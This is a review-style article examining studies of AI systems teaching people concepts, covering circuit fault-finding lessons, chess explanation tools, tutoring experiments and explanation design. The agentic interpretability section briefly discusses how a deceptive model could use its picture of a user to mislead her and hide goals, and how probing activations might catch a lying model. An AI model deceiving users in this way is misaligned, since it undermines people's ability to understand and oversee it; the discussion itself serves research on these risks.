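
The largest rise, in the group that learned merging first without explanations, was only about 16 of 160 attempts. The researchers' claim also covers quick sort, which picks one item and divides the rest into those lighter and those heavier than it. Combined use of both algorithms rose by about 9 and 11 percentage points in the two merging-first groups and by less than 3 in the others. This suggests that the lesson order encouraged some people to divide the problem. "Rediscovery" is still too strong a word, because the lesson had taught them merging and the instructions had told them to look for a connection between the two tasks.

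### Choosing the most informative test

Experts had to write templates by hand to turn the game and sorting programs into lessons, and a new subject needs new templates. In the fault-finding study, Ai and colleagues used language models for this instead.

The learner knows that exactly one gate in a circuit is faulty and keeps a bulb from lighting. She can add power to a cable partway along. If the bulb lights, the fault is among the gates that feed the bulb only through that cable. Otherwise, the fault is somewhere else.

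Suppose there are eight gates, each equally likely to be faulty. If a test separates two of them from the other six, the fault will be among the two a quarter of the time and among the six three-quarters of the time. The average number of suspects left is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 6 = 5. The information gained, in bits, is

−a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

where a is the share of suspects in the smaller group.

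| How the test divides eight suspects | Average number left | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 6.25 | 0.54 |
| 2 and 6 | 5.00 | 0.81 |
| 3 and 5 | 4.25 | 0.95 |
| 4 and 4 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The even split is best. Repeating it reduces eight suspects to four, then two, then one, so three tests are always enough. Checking gates one at a time would take 4.4 tests on average and could take as many as seven.

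The logic programming system learned this strategy as a sequence of five invented concepts, each from a single circuit. It first learned to identify the gates that feed the bulb only through a given point, then to divide the gates into two groups, count each group, find the most balanced division, and choose the test that produces it.

Two language models trained on computer code described these programs, and a third model turned their descriptions into plain English. Three models judged the resulting explanations on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, and generally rated them above those from a model working without the code descriptions. When the researchers applied the same method to the Island Game and merge sort, the judges also preferred its explanations to the handwritten templates from those trials (p < 0.001), including the material that had helped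 people win in two.

The 144 people in the human trial had three short lessons and then chose the first test to make in each problem. Despite the judges' high ratings, the participants' scores did not differ significantly between conditions for circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or ordered lists (p = 0.41).

The judges used the expert's texts as model answers, and Ai and colleagues don't report ratings for those texts, so the ratings don't show that the judges preferred the machine's texts to the expert's. The scoring may also have hidden some differences between the groups. Each answer's score was the information it gained divided by the most that could be gained in that problem, so a learner who chose a two–six split over an even one still got 81% of the credit.

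### Why the machine's texts may have failed

In the expert's 38-word explanation for the last lesson, the learner notes the sizes of the two groups for each possible test, then chooses the test whose smaller group is largest. The machine's explanation contains the same rule, but it is about 320 words long and introduces four named tools first, such as the "Circuit Divider". Ai and colleagues suspect that the extra reading outweighed any benefit, and note that the judging criteria didn't penalise it. Judges who look for depth and detail may well prefer a text that is harder to learn from.

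The machine's text for the second lesson also seems to be wrong. Suppose gates 1 and 2 have separate batteries and both feed gate 3, which feeds the bulb. The learner adds power between gates 1 and 3. If the bulb lights, gate 1 is faulty, and if not, the fault is in gate 2 or 3. A reader following the expert's text would get this division by grouping the gates whose outgoing cables all lead to the test point. A reader following the machine's text would instead group the gates that get all their power from the test point. No gate does, since gate 3 also needs power from gate 2, so all three gates would end up in the same group.

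Ai and colleagues chose this text because they judged it correct, so the human check apparently missed the reversal. The machine judges also missed mistakes. They gave one rejected explanation scores of 8, 6 and 9 out of 10, although it wrongly assumed that counting gates along a single path was enough. The visual feedback in the lessons may have limited the damage from the faulty text, but we can't tell from the trial how people would have done with a correct one.

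### The advantage among strong starters

The evidence in favour of the expert's texts comes from an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who did well on their first problem. On circuits, those who had read the expert's texts scored higher than those who had studied alone (d = 1.08, p = 0.046) and those who had read the machine's texts (d = 0.97, p = 0.038). The machine's texts gave no significant advantage over self-study (p = 0.75).

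These large effects come from small groups. If the strong starters were split across conditions in the same proportions as all participants, only about 16 of them read the expert's texts and about 16 studied alone. With groups of that size, a study can reliably detect only effects of about d = 1 or larger, so a difference that reaches significance will look large even if the true effect is modest.

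Another weakness is that the researchers identified strong starters by their performance on the first problem, which came after the lessons. The explanations may have influenced who did well on it, so the groups were no longer strictly random. The proportion of strong starters didn't differ significantly between conditions, which is reassuring, but a test before the lessons would have avoided the issue.

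Ai and colleagues found similar advantages in the other two subjects only after dividing people into smaller groups. On the list problems, the expert's texts helped strong starters who had spent longer reading. On the water pipes, they helped strong starters who had read quickly, and only on the harder problems. There is no obvious reason why the texts should help slower readers with lists but faster readers with pipes, so these results look more like chance than a real effect.

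Even if the advantage on circuits is real, it doesn't show that people teach better than language models. The two sets of texts differed in length and apparently accuracy, as well as authorship. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers asked them for a clear and concise explanation without setting a word limit. A newer model, or one of the same models with a 40-word limit, might have produced something close to the expert's rule.

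A decisive trial would vary author and length separately. An expert and a current language model would each write a short and a long explanation, and people would check all four by working through sample circuits. A fifth group would study alone for the same amount of time, and every group would see the same highlights in its feedback. The researchers would test everyone before the lessons and specify the comparison among strong starters in advance. With 64 people in each group, or 320 in all, they could compare 128 readers of short texts with 128 readers of long ones and reliably detect an effect of about d = 0.35. If only half the participants were strong starters, the researchers would need to recruit 640 people to detect the same effect in that half as reliably.

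The final test should also include circuits where the gates aren't equally likely to fail. If one gate out of eight causes half of all faults, the best first test separates that gate from the other seven. Someone who has only memorised "make the groups equal" would still split the gates into two groups of four.

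## Language models as teachers of machine concepts

Language models can put another agent's knowledge into words, as they did in the circuit trial, or teach concepts of their own. When a model describes another agent, it may be inaccurate or overlook the purpose of the agent's actions. To teach its own concepts, a model has to describe itself, and its description may be meaningless to people even if it reliably changes the model's behaviour.

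Chess and Go are good settings for studying how a language model explains another agent, because researchers can check the model's claims with an engine.

### Fluent comments that miss the point

In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such explanations are by asking language models to act as chess instructors and explain a move to an intermediate player. They split each comment into small claims and had another language model check each one with chess software. According to their example comment, moving the queen to e4 centralises it, attacks the bishop on b4 and prepares an invasion along the e-file. Only the first claim is true, because the queen doesn't attack b4 and a pawn on e5 blocks the file. All three claims sound equally natural, so a learner who needs the lesson would probably not be able to tell which one is true.

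Without outside help, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 22.0% of the checkable claims wrong and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 10.8% wrong. With an engine and tools that look up pieces and legal moves, their error rates fell to 9.2% and 7.5%. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these rates will soon be out of date.

With the tools, GPT-5.4 made far fewer mistakes but came no closer to covering what the experts thought was important. Hebbar and colleagues took the main ideas from expert commentary on 125 moves and counted how many appeared in each model's comments. GPT-5.4 covered 44.6% of them without the tools and 44.0% with them. Two other models improved a good deal with the tools, but the best result, from Gemini, was still only 60.9%. The measure is strict, because a sound explanation gets no credit if the expert gave a different one.

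A comment on a chess move can easily be true without explaining the move. Many features of a position are visible as soon as the move is made, such as a queen in the centre or a rook on an open file, and chess books are full of phrases describing them. But the reason for the move may lie several moves ahead, or in something the opponent can no longer do. In the AlphaZero position described earlier, "the queen retreats to the back rank" is accurate but doesn't explain why the queen moved there.

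A language model that grades comments on its own is also a poor safeguard. Hebbar and colleagues found 264 comments in which at least half of the claims were wrong. An earlier grading system, also based on a language model, gave 39.8% of them at least four out of five for relevance. Their own system does better because it has to consult the chess software, but it still missed 21% of a small set of errors that four experienced players had all confidently identified, so the true error rates are probably somewhat higher than reported.

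### Instructions for one position

In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) gave a language model a chess engine's plan to describe. For each puzzle, they recorded the engine's best move, the opponent's three strongest replies, the best answer to each reply, and so on to the end of the puzzle. The language model then turned this tree of moves into a short paragraph. They judged the paragraph by how well someone could play with its help, measured by the estimated chance of winning from the final position.

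The descriptions were first tested on o3, an OpenAI language model. It averaged 62% without help, 81% with a description and 85% with the full tree, while perfect play would have scored 88%. With a list of the puzzle's themes, such as "fork", it averaged 61%. A player can learn from a theme what kind of idea to look for, but not which piece to move.

The researchers then recruited 30 university students to solve 30 puzzles from a children's book on tactics. Each student had no help on ten puzzles, the book's solution on ten, and the machine's description on ten.

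| Opponent's replies | No help | Book's solution | Machine's description | Perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest reply only | 45% | 57% | 60% | 72% |
| Worst result among three strong replies | 44% | 53% | 51% | 72% |

Both kinds of text helped. The differences between them are small and point in opposite directions, so they give no good reason to prefer either.

The text stayed on the screen while the students played, so the experiment measured how well they played with help rather than what they learned. In one puzzle, both texts give the same plan of capturing on d5 with the queen and then forking the king and queen with a knight. The machine's version mislabels the piece on d5 as a pawn, but a student could still follow it to the right moves without getting any better at finding the next fork. Giving the students a few new puzzles without text at the end of the session would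 have shown whether they had learned anything.

### Does the idea hold elsewhere?

An explanation that teaches should contain an idea that also applies to other positions. In October 2026, Press and Golubev published a way to test this automatically. They call such an idea a motif, for example "Black has a pawn on d6", and have the language model write it as a short computer program that returns yes or no for any position.

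They started with 100 positions from master games in which the best move gives a modest advantage and a weaker move loses it. The chess engine Stockfish continued play from both moves along several lines, which produced three groups of positions:

- good positions, which follow the best move and keep the advantage
- bad positions, which follow the weaker move
- near misses, which start with the best move, but in which the same player later makes a weaker move and loses the advantage

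The language model sees four good positions and four bad ones and proposes a motif. The researchers then run the motif on 24 positions it hasn't seen, eight from each group:

score = the lowest of (share of good positions where the motif is true, share of bad positions where it is false, share of near misses where it is false)

The near misses are meant to catch accidental differences between the good and bad positions. In one example, Black has a pawn on d6 in the good position but not in the bad one. The pawn is still on d6 after Black goes wrong later in the good line, so it can't be what made the position good. A motif's score is its lowest share of right answers among the good positions, the bad positions and the near misses, so good results in two groups can't hide a failure in the third. A motif that is right for seven of the eight good positions, six of the bad ones and two of the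 near misses is right 15 times out of 24, but it scores only 25%.

When Press and Golubev simply asked language models for motifs, most scored badly. One motif from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 checked whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. Every near miss passed this check, so the motif scored zero.

### How BinProp finds reusable ideas

BinProp, short for "binary properties", has the language model build a collection of general motifs before it explains any particular move. The model works with 200,000 positions, half of them clearly better for the player to move and half clearly worse. It proposes a motif, and the system calculates

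gap = share of winning positions where the motif is true − share of losing positions where it is true

The motif "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if the gap is more than one percentage point and the motif doesn't largely repeat one already kept. When a proposal fails, the model is given the reason, with examples, and prompted for another. The process runs for 100 rounds.

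To explain a move, BinProp searches its collection for motifs that are true in the four good positions and false in the four bad ones. It scores each motif by multiplying how well it fits by its gap, and a language model then puts the top three into words.

| Model | Average score when asked directly | Average score with BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
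| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |

All eight models tested improved, most of them by a large margin, but their scores are still low. A program that answered yes or no at random for each position would average about 35% on this measure, more than any model achieved. The comparison is a little unfair to BinProp. A real feature of a position tends to persist in the positions that follow from it, so a bad motif is often wrong about a whole group and scores close to zero, whereas random answers are right about half the time in every group. Still, a player who used a typical BinProp explanation to judge related positions would often be wrong.

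Press and Golubev suggest that choosing better among the motifs could raise the scores. Using the test results to pick the best motif for each position from all eight models raises the average to 66%. But each position has up to 24 motifs to choose from, and picking the best of 24 random programs in the same way would give about 60%. In a separate test on four models, BinProp's ranking was no better overall than a random choice among motifs that fitted the example positions. Checking the fit mattered much more. Without that check, one model's score fell from about 18% to below 2%.

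The same method worked in Go, with the engine KataGo in place of Stockfish. Fable 5's average rose from 15.9% to 31.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 24.5% to 30.0%. When asked directly, models often proposed patterns tied to fixed points on the board. With BinProp, they found ideas that apply anywhere on the board, such as comparing how many stones each side has in groups close to capture.

### A useful idea need not be the engine's reason

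Press and Golubev state that their score doesn't test whether a motif reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. BinProp uses the engine's moves and evaluations but doesn't analyze the inside of its network, unlike the search for concept vectors in AlphaZero. If the good positions all have active white pieces, for example, a rule about active pieces could help a player even when the engine prefers the move because of something else that usually occurs with them.

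Many of the motifs are also familiar to any club player, such as having more material or keeping both bishops. A few are less obvious, such as one of Opus 5's that compares the share of each side's legal moves that risk losing the moved piece. Nobody could calculate this during a game, though a player might learn to sense it. Fable 5 combined several ideas in 19 of its 20 motifs, so one motif can be true for different reasons in different positions. This may help its score, but it makes the motif harder to learn, and it is far from the minimal unit of knowledge that Schut and colleagues meant by a concept.

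The score applies to the program, not to the English text that a person would read. The researchers also asked 15 titled chess players to choose between English explanations produced with and without BinProp. The players preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance. It was stronger on questions where all the players agreed, but those questions are a selected group. The players judged which explanation was better but did not then try to use it.

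### Models that play and explain

A language model might explain chess better if it could also play well. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, built such a model, QUEEN, by connecting the network of Leela Chess Zero to a small language model. They first trained the connection with questions about the board, such as which pieces stand on a given file. They then trained the model on explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, and finally on its own analysis for seven rounds. In each round, QUEEN explained the positions after three candidate moves, another language model merged those explanations into one for the original position, and QUEEN trained on the result.

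QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, on a scale where the median grandmaster has 2730 and GPT-5.6 Sol has 2071, but its explanations did not improve to match. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 and itself 3.61 for the use of chess ideas, which included avoiding false claims. The judge may have favoured its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues also point out that QUEEN can't learn from the practice rounds to name a pattern it has never seen described, and that a false description in one round can carry over into the next.

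In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 538 times. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that QUEEN does more than attach an explanation to Leela's choice. But it also means that QUEEN's explanations can't be read as accounts of why Leela plays as it does.

*Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines what is lost when a chess engine passes its knowledge to a language model as text. The researchers trained two versions of a language model. Both received a written summary of the engine's preferred moves and evaluations, but one, called LLAMIA, also received the engine's internal activations, converted into 32 vectors that the model could process like words. LLAMIA did better on a set of six chess tasks, including commentary. The researchers call this performance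 gap the "verbalization debt" and report that it grew during training and persisted in larger models.

A person can't take in the 32 vectors that LLAMIA receives, so to teach people, LLAMIA still has to put their content into words or examples. Harini S I and colleagues report that people preferred LLAMIA's commentary to the other version's for its strategic insight and depth of explanation. This is encouraging, but it again shows only a preference.

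None of these evaluations measured what people could do afterwards without the text. Cui and colleagues came closest, because their students had to play.

### A model that builds a picture of its user

Kim and colleagues are more interested in the concepts that language models themselves have. They propose agentic interpretability, a conversation in which the model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it. The model works out what the user knows and where she is confused, and uses this to decide what to explain next. In the process, she comes to understand the model better. The model's information about her may just be the earlier part of the conversation (for example, her saying that she had never heard of gravitational waves), or it may be an explicit record that the model updates.

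One paper describes a hypothetical version of AlphaZero built on a language model. The system would talk to a chess player, find that she understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and design puzzles for that gap. It would introduce a superhuman concept in small steps under a made-up name, and she could ask questions at any point. The paper's other examples are also hypothetical, since it argues for a line of research and reports no experiment.

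Kim and colleagues give several reasons to pursue this approach. A model without information about its user has to guess what she needs or explain everything at length, which may work for a simple idea but wastes effort on a hard one. They also value people's understanding for its own sake, because otherwise people, especially those without technical training, may fall further behind the systems they use. Finally, writing in 2025, they thought that language models were still largely cooperative and that people could still understand most of what the models had learned, which made it a good time to develop these methods.

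The proposal depends on that cooperation. A deceptive model could use its understanding of the user to mislead her more effectively, and a conversation can easily miss the behaviour that matters most. Kim and colleagues concede that methods for examining a network's internals may be better suited to safety-critical work, such as looking for hidden goals. They suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while changing its activations, then comparing its account with the observed effects. A lying model would have to keep its account consistent with changes it didn't control.

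Even an honest model may be unable to explain why it behaves as it does. Kim and colleagues compare it to native speakers, who produce grammatical sentences but can't state the rules. They hope that a person's questions about hypothetical cases will help the person and the model work out the explanation together. That seems reasonable, but it makes the model more like a cooperative research subject than a teacher who knows the material.

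One of Kim's co-authors warns that a model that gets better at working out what people believe may also get better at deceiving them. The co-author would therefore hesitate to recommend the technique as standard practice without better solutions to deception. A critic of the proposal doubted that it would help with "gradual disempowerment", the worry that people will slowly lose influence as AI systems take over more decisions. People may hand over those decisions because they benefit from doing so, even if they fully understand the consequences. Better explanations wouldn't remove that incentive, but they might weaken it by making it less costly to keep a person involved who understands what the system is doing.

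### Testing a lesson that the learner helps to write

If everyone in a trial reads the same text, researchers can repeat the lesson exactly and change one part at a time. In a conversation, each reply from the learner changes what the model does next. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop", meaning that the person's responses are part of the method under test. Two learners who start with the same question may soon get different lessons, and the model may also respond differently to nearly identical replies, which makes it hard to tell which part of the lesson helped.

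This is less of an obstacle to finding out whether the method works at all. Researchers can randomly assign people to a conversation or to a fixed text that takes the same time, then give everyone the same unaided test. To check whether the model's picture of the user matters, they could have a third group read transcripts of other people's conversations. This group would get the same explanations, but chosen for someone else. To practice answering questions too, they should answer each one before reading the original learner's reply.

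Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people during development, because trials with people are slow and expensive. The results from Cui and colleagues give some reason for caution. With the harder choice of replies, o3 improved more with the machine's descriptions than with the book's, while the students on average did slightly better with the book's. The difference among the students is too small to prove much, but a text can help a language model more than it helps a person.

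### A new word for a concept

A concept is easier to talk about when it has a name. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) names a concept by adding a new word, or neologism, to a language model's vocabulary. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The method trains only the new word's embedding and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

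To teach a word for "one sentence long", for example, they collect questions, add a request for a "[new word] answer" to each, and pair them with one-sentence answers. In its simplest form, training then looks for the embedding e that minimises

−Σ log p(example answer | question with the new word, e)

The sum is over all the examples, and p is the probability the model gives to the example answer. A smaller total means the new word makes such answers more likely. The researchers got better results with a version that also compares each example with the model's usual answer. They used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google, and 2,100 training examples for each of seven simple concepts.

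They then asked the model what the new word meant, which they call self-verbalization. The training examples never described the concept, so the model could not repeat a definition. For a word trained on deliberately wrong answers, the model described answers that lack coherence or meaning and often break off mid-sentence.

A description like this could be an invention, so Hewitt and colleagues check it with what they call plug-in evaluation. They take the prompt that contained the new word, replace the word with the model's description, and see whether the answers change in the same way:

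share of the effect = (result with the description − usual result) ÷ (result in the training examples − usual result)

A value of 100% means that the description changes the model's answers as much as the training examples differ from its usual ones.

| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
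| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions generally work well, so the model's account of a new word is often more than a guess. The exception in the table is the word for answers that use "like" a lot, which the model could follow but not describe well. The description of the word for wrong answers had more effect than the word itself, but it would lead a reader to expect broken, incoherent text rather than a fluent but false answer.

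### The case of "lack"

In an informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of its new word for one-sentence answers. One of them was "lack". This seemed to have little to do with brevity, but they put it into the prompt anyway and asked questions followed by a request for "a lack answer". The average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so the share of the effect was

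(15.8 − 42.9) ÷ (1.2 − 42.9) = 65%

The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been given the new embedding. Its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Gemma gave little more than a list of ingredients when a prompt used the word to ask for a tiramisu recipe.

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that seems unrelated to the concept when people read it but consistently affects language models. They noticed that it shares no word pieces with real synonyms such as "laconic", which rules out shared pieces as the explanation. However, any strange request might keep a model from giving its usual long answer, so a fair test would compare "lack" with other odd words. Both models come from Google, so the result may not extend to other companies' models.

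"Lack" passes the plug-in test reasonably well, but it fails as an explanation because someone who learned that the new word means "lack" would not guess that it produces short answers. By contrast, people can often understand BinProp's motifs, but nobody has shown that the engine uses them. A good explanation of a machine's concept has to be connected to what the machine does and make sense to the learner, and the plug-in test checks only the connection.

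These experiments show that a model can describe concepts people already know, such as brevity and flattery, but not that it can teach a new one. Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would give a higher probability. People have no everyday name for that quality, so it is a better candidate for a concept that originates in the machine. To test whether the model can teach it, researchers could show two groups the same pairs of answers, marking the one with the higher probability under the stronger model, and give only one group Gemma's description of the new word. Both groups would then try to pick the higher-probability answer in new pairs.

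## Fitting the explanation to what the learner already believes

When an agent gives people its answer and reasons, they often make better decisions with its help but don't decide any better without it afterwards. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which recommendations with explanations did not improve people's own decisions, although the explanations contained facts they could have learned from.

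There are two plausible reasons. A person who can see the answer has little need to work anything out. And most explanations justify the agent's answer without mentioning the person's own, so she never learns why hers was wrong.

### A tutor that withholds the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a study of nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised and took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with textbooks and notes, with a chat program based on OpenAI's GPT-4, or with a version of that program that had guardrails.

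The two programs looked the same to students but had different hidden instructions. The plain version was told to tutor the student and follow her requests. The guarded version also had the correct solution and the teachers' notes on common mistakes. It was told to ask for the student's work first, give the smallest possible hint, and never give the full solution.

The 2024 working paper on the experiment, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes a problem about finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A student may take the 2 in front of x for the slope, which is actually 2/3. The guarded tutor's notes include this mistake, so the tutor tells her that the equation isn't yet in the form that shows the slope. Students using the plain version could just ask for the answer, and that was their most common message.

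| Resources during practice | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chat program | 42% | 27% |
| Guarded tutor | 65% | 32% |

Compared with the textbook group, the plain program raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged (an estimated effect of −0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points), so it prevented the harm but taught students no more than their textbooks did. Students misjudged these effects. Those with the plain program didn't think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

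The guarded version changed two things, so it is hard to tell why it was safer. The plain program answered only about half of the practice problems correctly, so students might have learned its mistakes. However, on problems where its reasoning was wrong more often, students' practice scores fell but their scores on the matching exam problems did not fall significantly further. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mostly copied answers without engaging with them. This is likely, but the evidence is indirect. Testing a program that always had the correct solution and gave it on request would separate the harm done by copying from the harm done by errors.

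The guarded tutor relied on teachers' knowledge of common mistakes. For a concept that a machine has learned, a designer has to find another way to discover what people tend to get wrong.

### Predicting what a person would choose

Buçinca and colleagues built a system that does this using records of people's choices. The task was to pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, given her age, fitness, goals and preferences. They designed the task to resemble choosing a medical treatment, where several considerations compete, but to be easy for untrained people to understand.

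The system uses a weighted sum to score how well each exercise fits the person. One set of weights comes from the rankings of an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement. Another comes from the choices online workers made without help. The system predicts that, instead of the agent's recommendation, a person might choose whichever other exercise scores highest under the workers' weights.

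The article's example is Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who isn't very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor and group activities. The agent recommends pilates, but the system predicts that people would choose resistance training. Invented figures show how this can happen:

| Feature (invented figures) | Pilates | Resistance training | Expert's weight | Workers' weight | Pilates' advantage under expert's weights |
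|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits her fitness | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Builds muscle | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Improves flexibility | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | +6 |
| Indoors, in a group | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the expert's weights, pilates scores 11 and resistance training 7. With the workers' weights, resistance training wins by 11 to 9. The last column gives the content of the explanation. For each feature, it is

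expert's weight × (fit of the agent's choice − fit of the predicted choice)

Features with a value of zero can be left out because they don't distinguish the two exercises. A language model then turns the remaining differences into sentences.

A one-sided explanation for Natalie gives all the reasons in favour of pilates. Its intensity suits her fitness, it builds strength and flexibility, and she can do it indoors with other people. A learner who had chosen resistance training could agree with all of this and still not know why that choice was worse.

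The contrastive explanation starts from the choice the learner probably made: "Many people would pick resistance training, which may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility, and Natalie wants both." This explanation is shorter and includes what was right about the learner's idea, but she still has to work out the general lesson that she gives muscle too much weight and flexibility too little.

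### What people could do afterwards

The analysis covered 628 people. Each made five choices alone, 14 with the assigned kind of help, and five more alone. The researchers simulated the agent so that it was right in ten of the 14 cases. The scores below for unaided skill are adjusted for how well people did before the lesson. The d values compare each group with people who had no help at any stage.

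| Help during the 14 choices | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, unaided | d against no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 32% | – |
| Answer and one-sided explanation | 58% | 39% | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Contrast with a random choice | not given here | 41% | 0.40 |
| Contrast with the person's own first guess | 57% | 43% | 0.47 |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 56% | 47% | 0.65 |

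In a direct comparison, the explanation that drew a contrast with the predicted choice also improved people's skill more than the one-sided explanation did (d = 0.35, p = 0.02). People decided about equally well with either while the agent was there, so a designer who measured only aided decisions would have missed the difference. The difference in skill was about 0.4 of a question on a five-question test, which is modest but came from a change in wording alone.

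The comparison with no help is probably a little too favourable to the agent's help, because Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20% only if they had received that help. The same rule applied to every kind of explanation, so it doesn't obviously favour the contrastive explanations over the one-sided one.

The evidence that predicting people's beliefs helped is weaker. Contrasts with the predicted exercise led to higher scores than contrasts with a random one, but the difference was only marginally significant (d = 0.26, p = 0.09). The article's statistics imply groups of 125 and 146 people, enough to reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.34 or more. The random exercise was also often a reasonable choice for the person described, which may have reduced the difference. A good prediction should matter more in medicine, where most treatments would be absurd for a given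 patient.

The system used the same set of workers' weights for everybody, whereas the particle filter in the robot lessons revised its estimate of each learner. People's choices varied considerably, so separate predictions for each person might work better, but the experiment did not test this.

Contrastive explanations did not protect people from the agent's mistakes. When the agent was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time, whether they saw the one-sided explanation or the predicted contrast. Only 14% of their answers in these cases were correct, compared with 29% for people without help. The simulated agent's wrong recommendation was usually the mistake people were already likely to make, and the explanation then compared it with something worse.

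### Explanations with and without feedback

Telling people the correct answer could help them notice such mistakes. An explanation indicates which features the agent relied on, and the correct answer shows whether relying on them worked. Without the correct answer, learners can judge the explanation only by how convincing it sounds.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, first released in December 2025, looked for this pattern in the 74 studies covered by an earlier meta-analysis of people working with AI systems. The researchers recorded which experimental conditions told people the correct answer after each case, then compared

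synergy = (joint performance − performance of the better one alone) ÷ standard deviation

A positive value means that the person and the agent together beat both the person alone and the agent alone.

| Conditions with explanations | Number of results | Estimated synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

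The result is clearly negative without feedback and probably positive with it, though the interval with feedback includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference among conditions without explanations.

This pattern can't establish that feedback caused the better results, because none of the 74 studies randomly gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others. Studies that offered feedback may have differed in other ways. For example, researchers may be more likely to give feedback on tasks with clear right answers, where people can also check an explanation more easily. The original meta-analysis also found better joint results when people were more accurate than the agent on their own, so the pattern could also appear if people outperformed the agent more often in the studies with feedback.

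Berger and colleagues checked the earlier meta-analysis's alternative explanations one at a time, and the effect kept the same direction. This makes each one less likely to be responsible on its own, but it doesn't rule out a combination of them or a factor nobody recorded. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, so the 24 results with both feedback and explanations come from a small number of research designs.

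Even if feedback caused the better results, people might have learned only when to trust the agent. In three studies with detailed records, people came to agree more with an agent that outperformed them, provided they had useful information. An experiment could settle both questions by randomly assigning people to practise with or without explanations and with or without feedback, then testing everyone unaided.

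### Carrying an explanation to a related task

A learner's beliefs may also come from an earlier lesson. Someone who has learned how an agent estimates the risk of diabetes may assume that it estimates the risk of heart disease in the same way. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) try to correct this assumption by explaining the new task as changes to the old one.

Their explanations are lists of weights, one for each feature, such as age or blood pressure. The weights for a new task are

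new weight = scale × old weight

and the method keeps as many scales as possible close to 1, so that the learner has few changes to remember. In their example, body mass index has about the same influence on both diseases, while age has 1.6 times as much influence on heart disease. If each year above the average age added 0.5 points to the diabetes score, it would add 0.8 points to the heart disease score.

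In the main experiment, 400 people estimated an agent's outputs for two diseases or two kinds of air pollution. All of them saw explanations for one task. For the other, they saw no explanation, the explanation for the wrong task, a separate list of weights, or the changes from the old list. In each of 20 rounds, they made an estimate with the correct weights hidden. They then saw the explanation, if there was one, revised their estimate, and saw the right answer.

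Wang and colleagues report that the list of changes best helped people understand the second task and how it related to the first. The results were less consistent for health than for pollution. In a smaller study with interviews, people without an explanation for the second task tended to reuse the old weights, and some who were given two separate lists found them hard to remember.

Another experiment, with 222 people, changed the features instead of the task, for example by replacing body mass index and blood pressure with height and weight. People then needed a grid showing how every new feature related to the old ones. The grid helped them judge those relationships, but in the health version they estimated the agent's outputs about as well with an ordinary separate explanation. In the interviews, two participants who studied public administration and nursing did not understand the grid.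 As with the long texts in the circuit trial, the extra information could take more effort than it saved.

"Transfer" has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier tests with circuits and water pipes. People were told how the second task differed from the first, so they didn't have to discover what the two tasks had in common. Testing them on a third disease without an explanation would show whether they had learned anything they could extend on their own.

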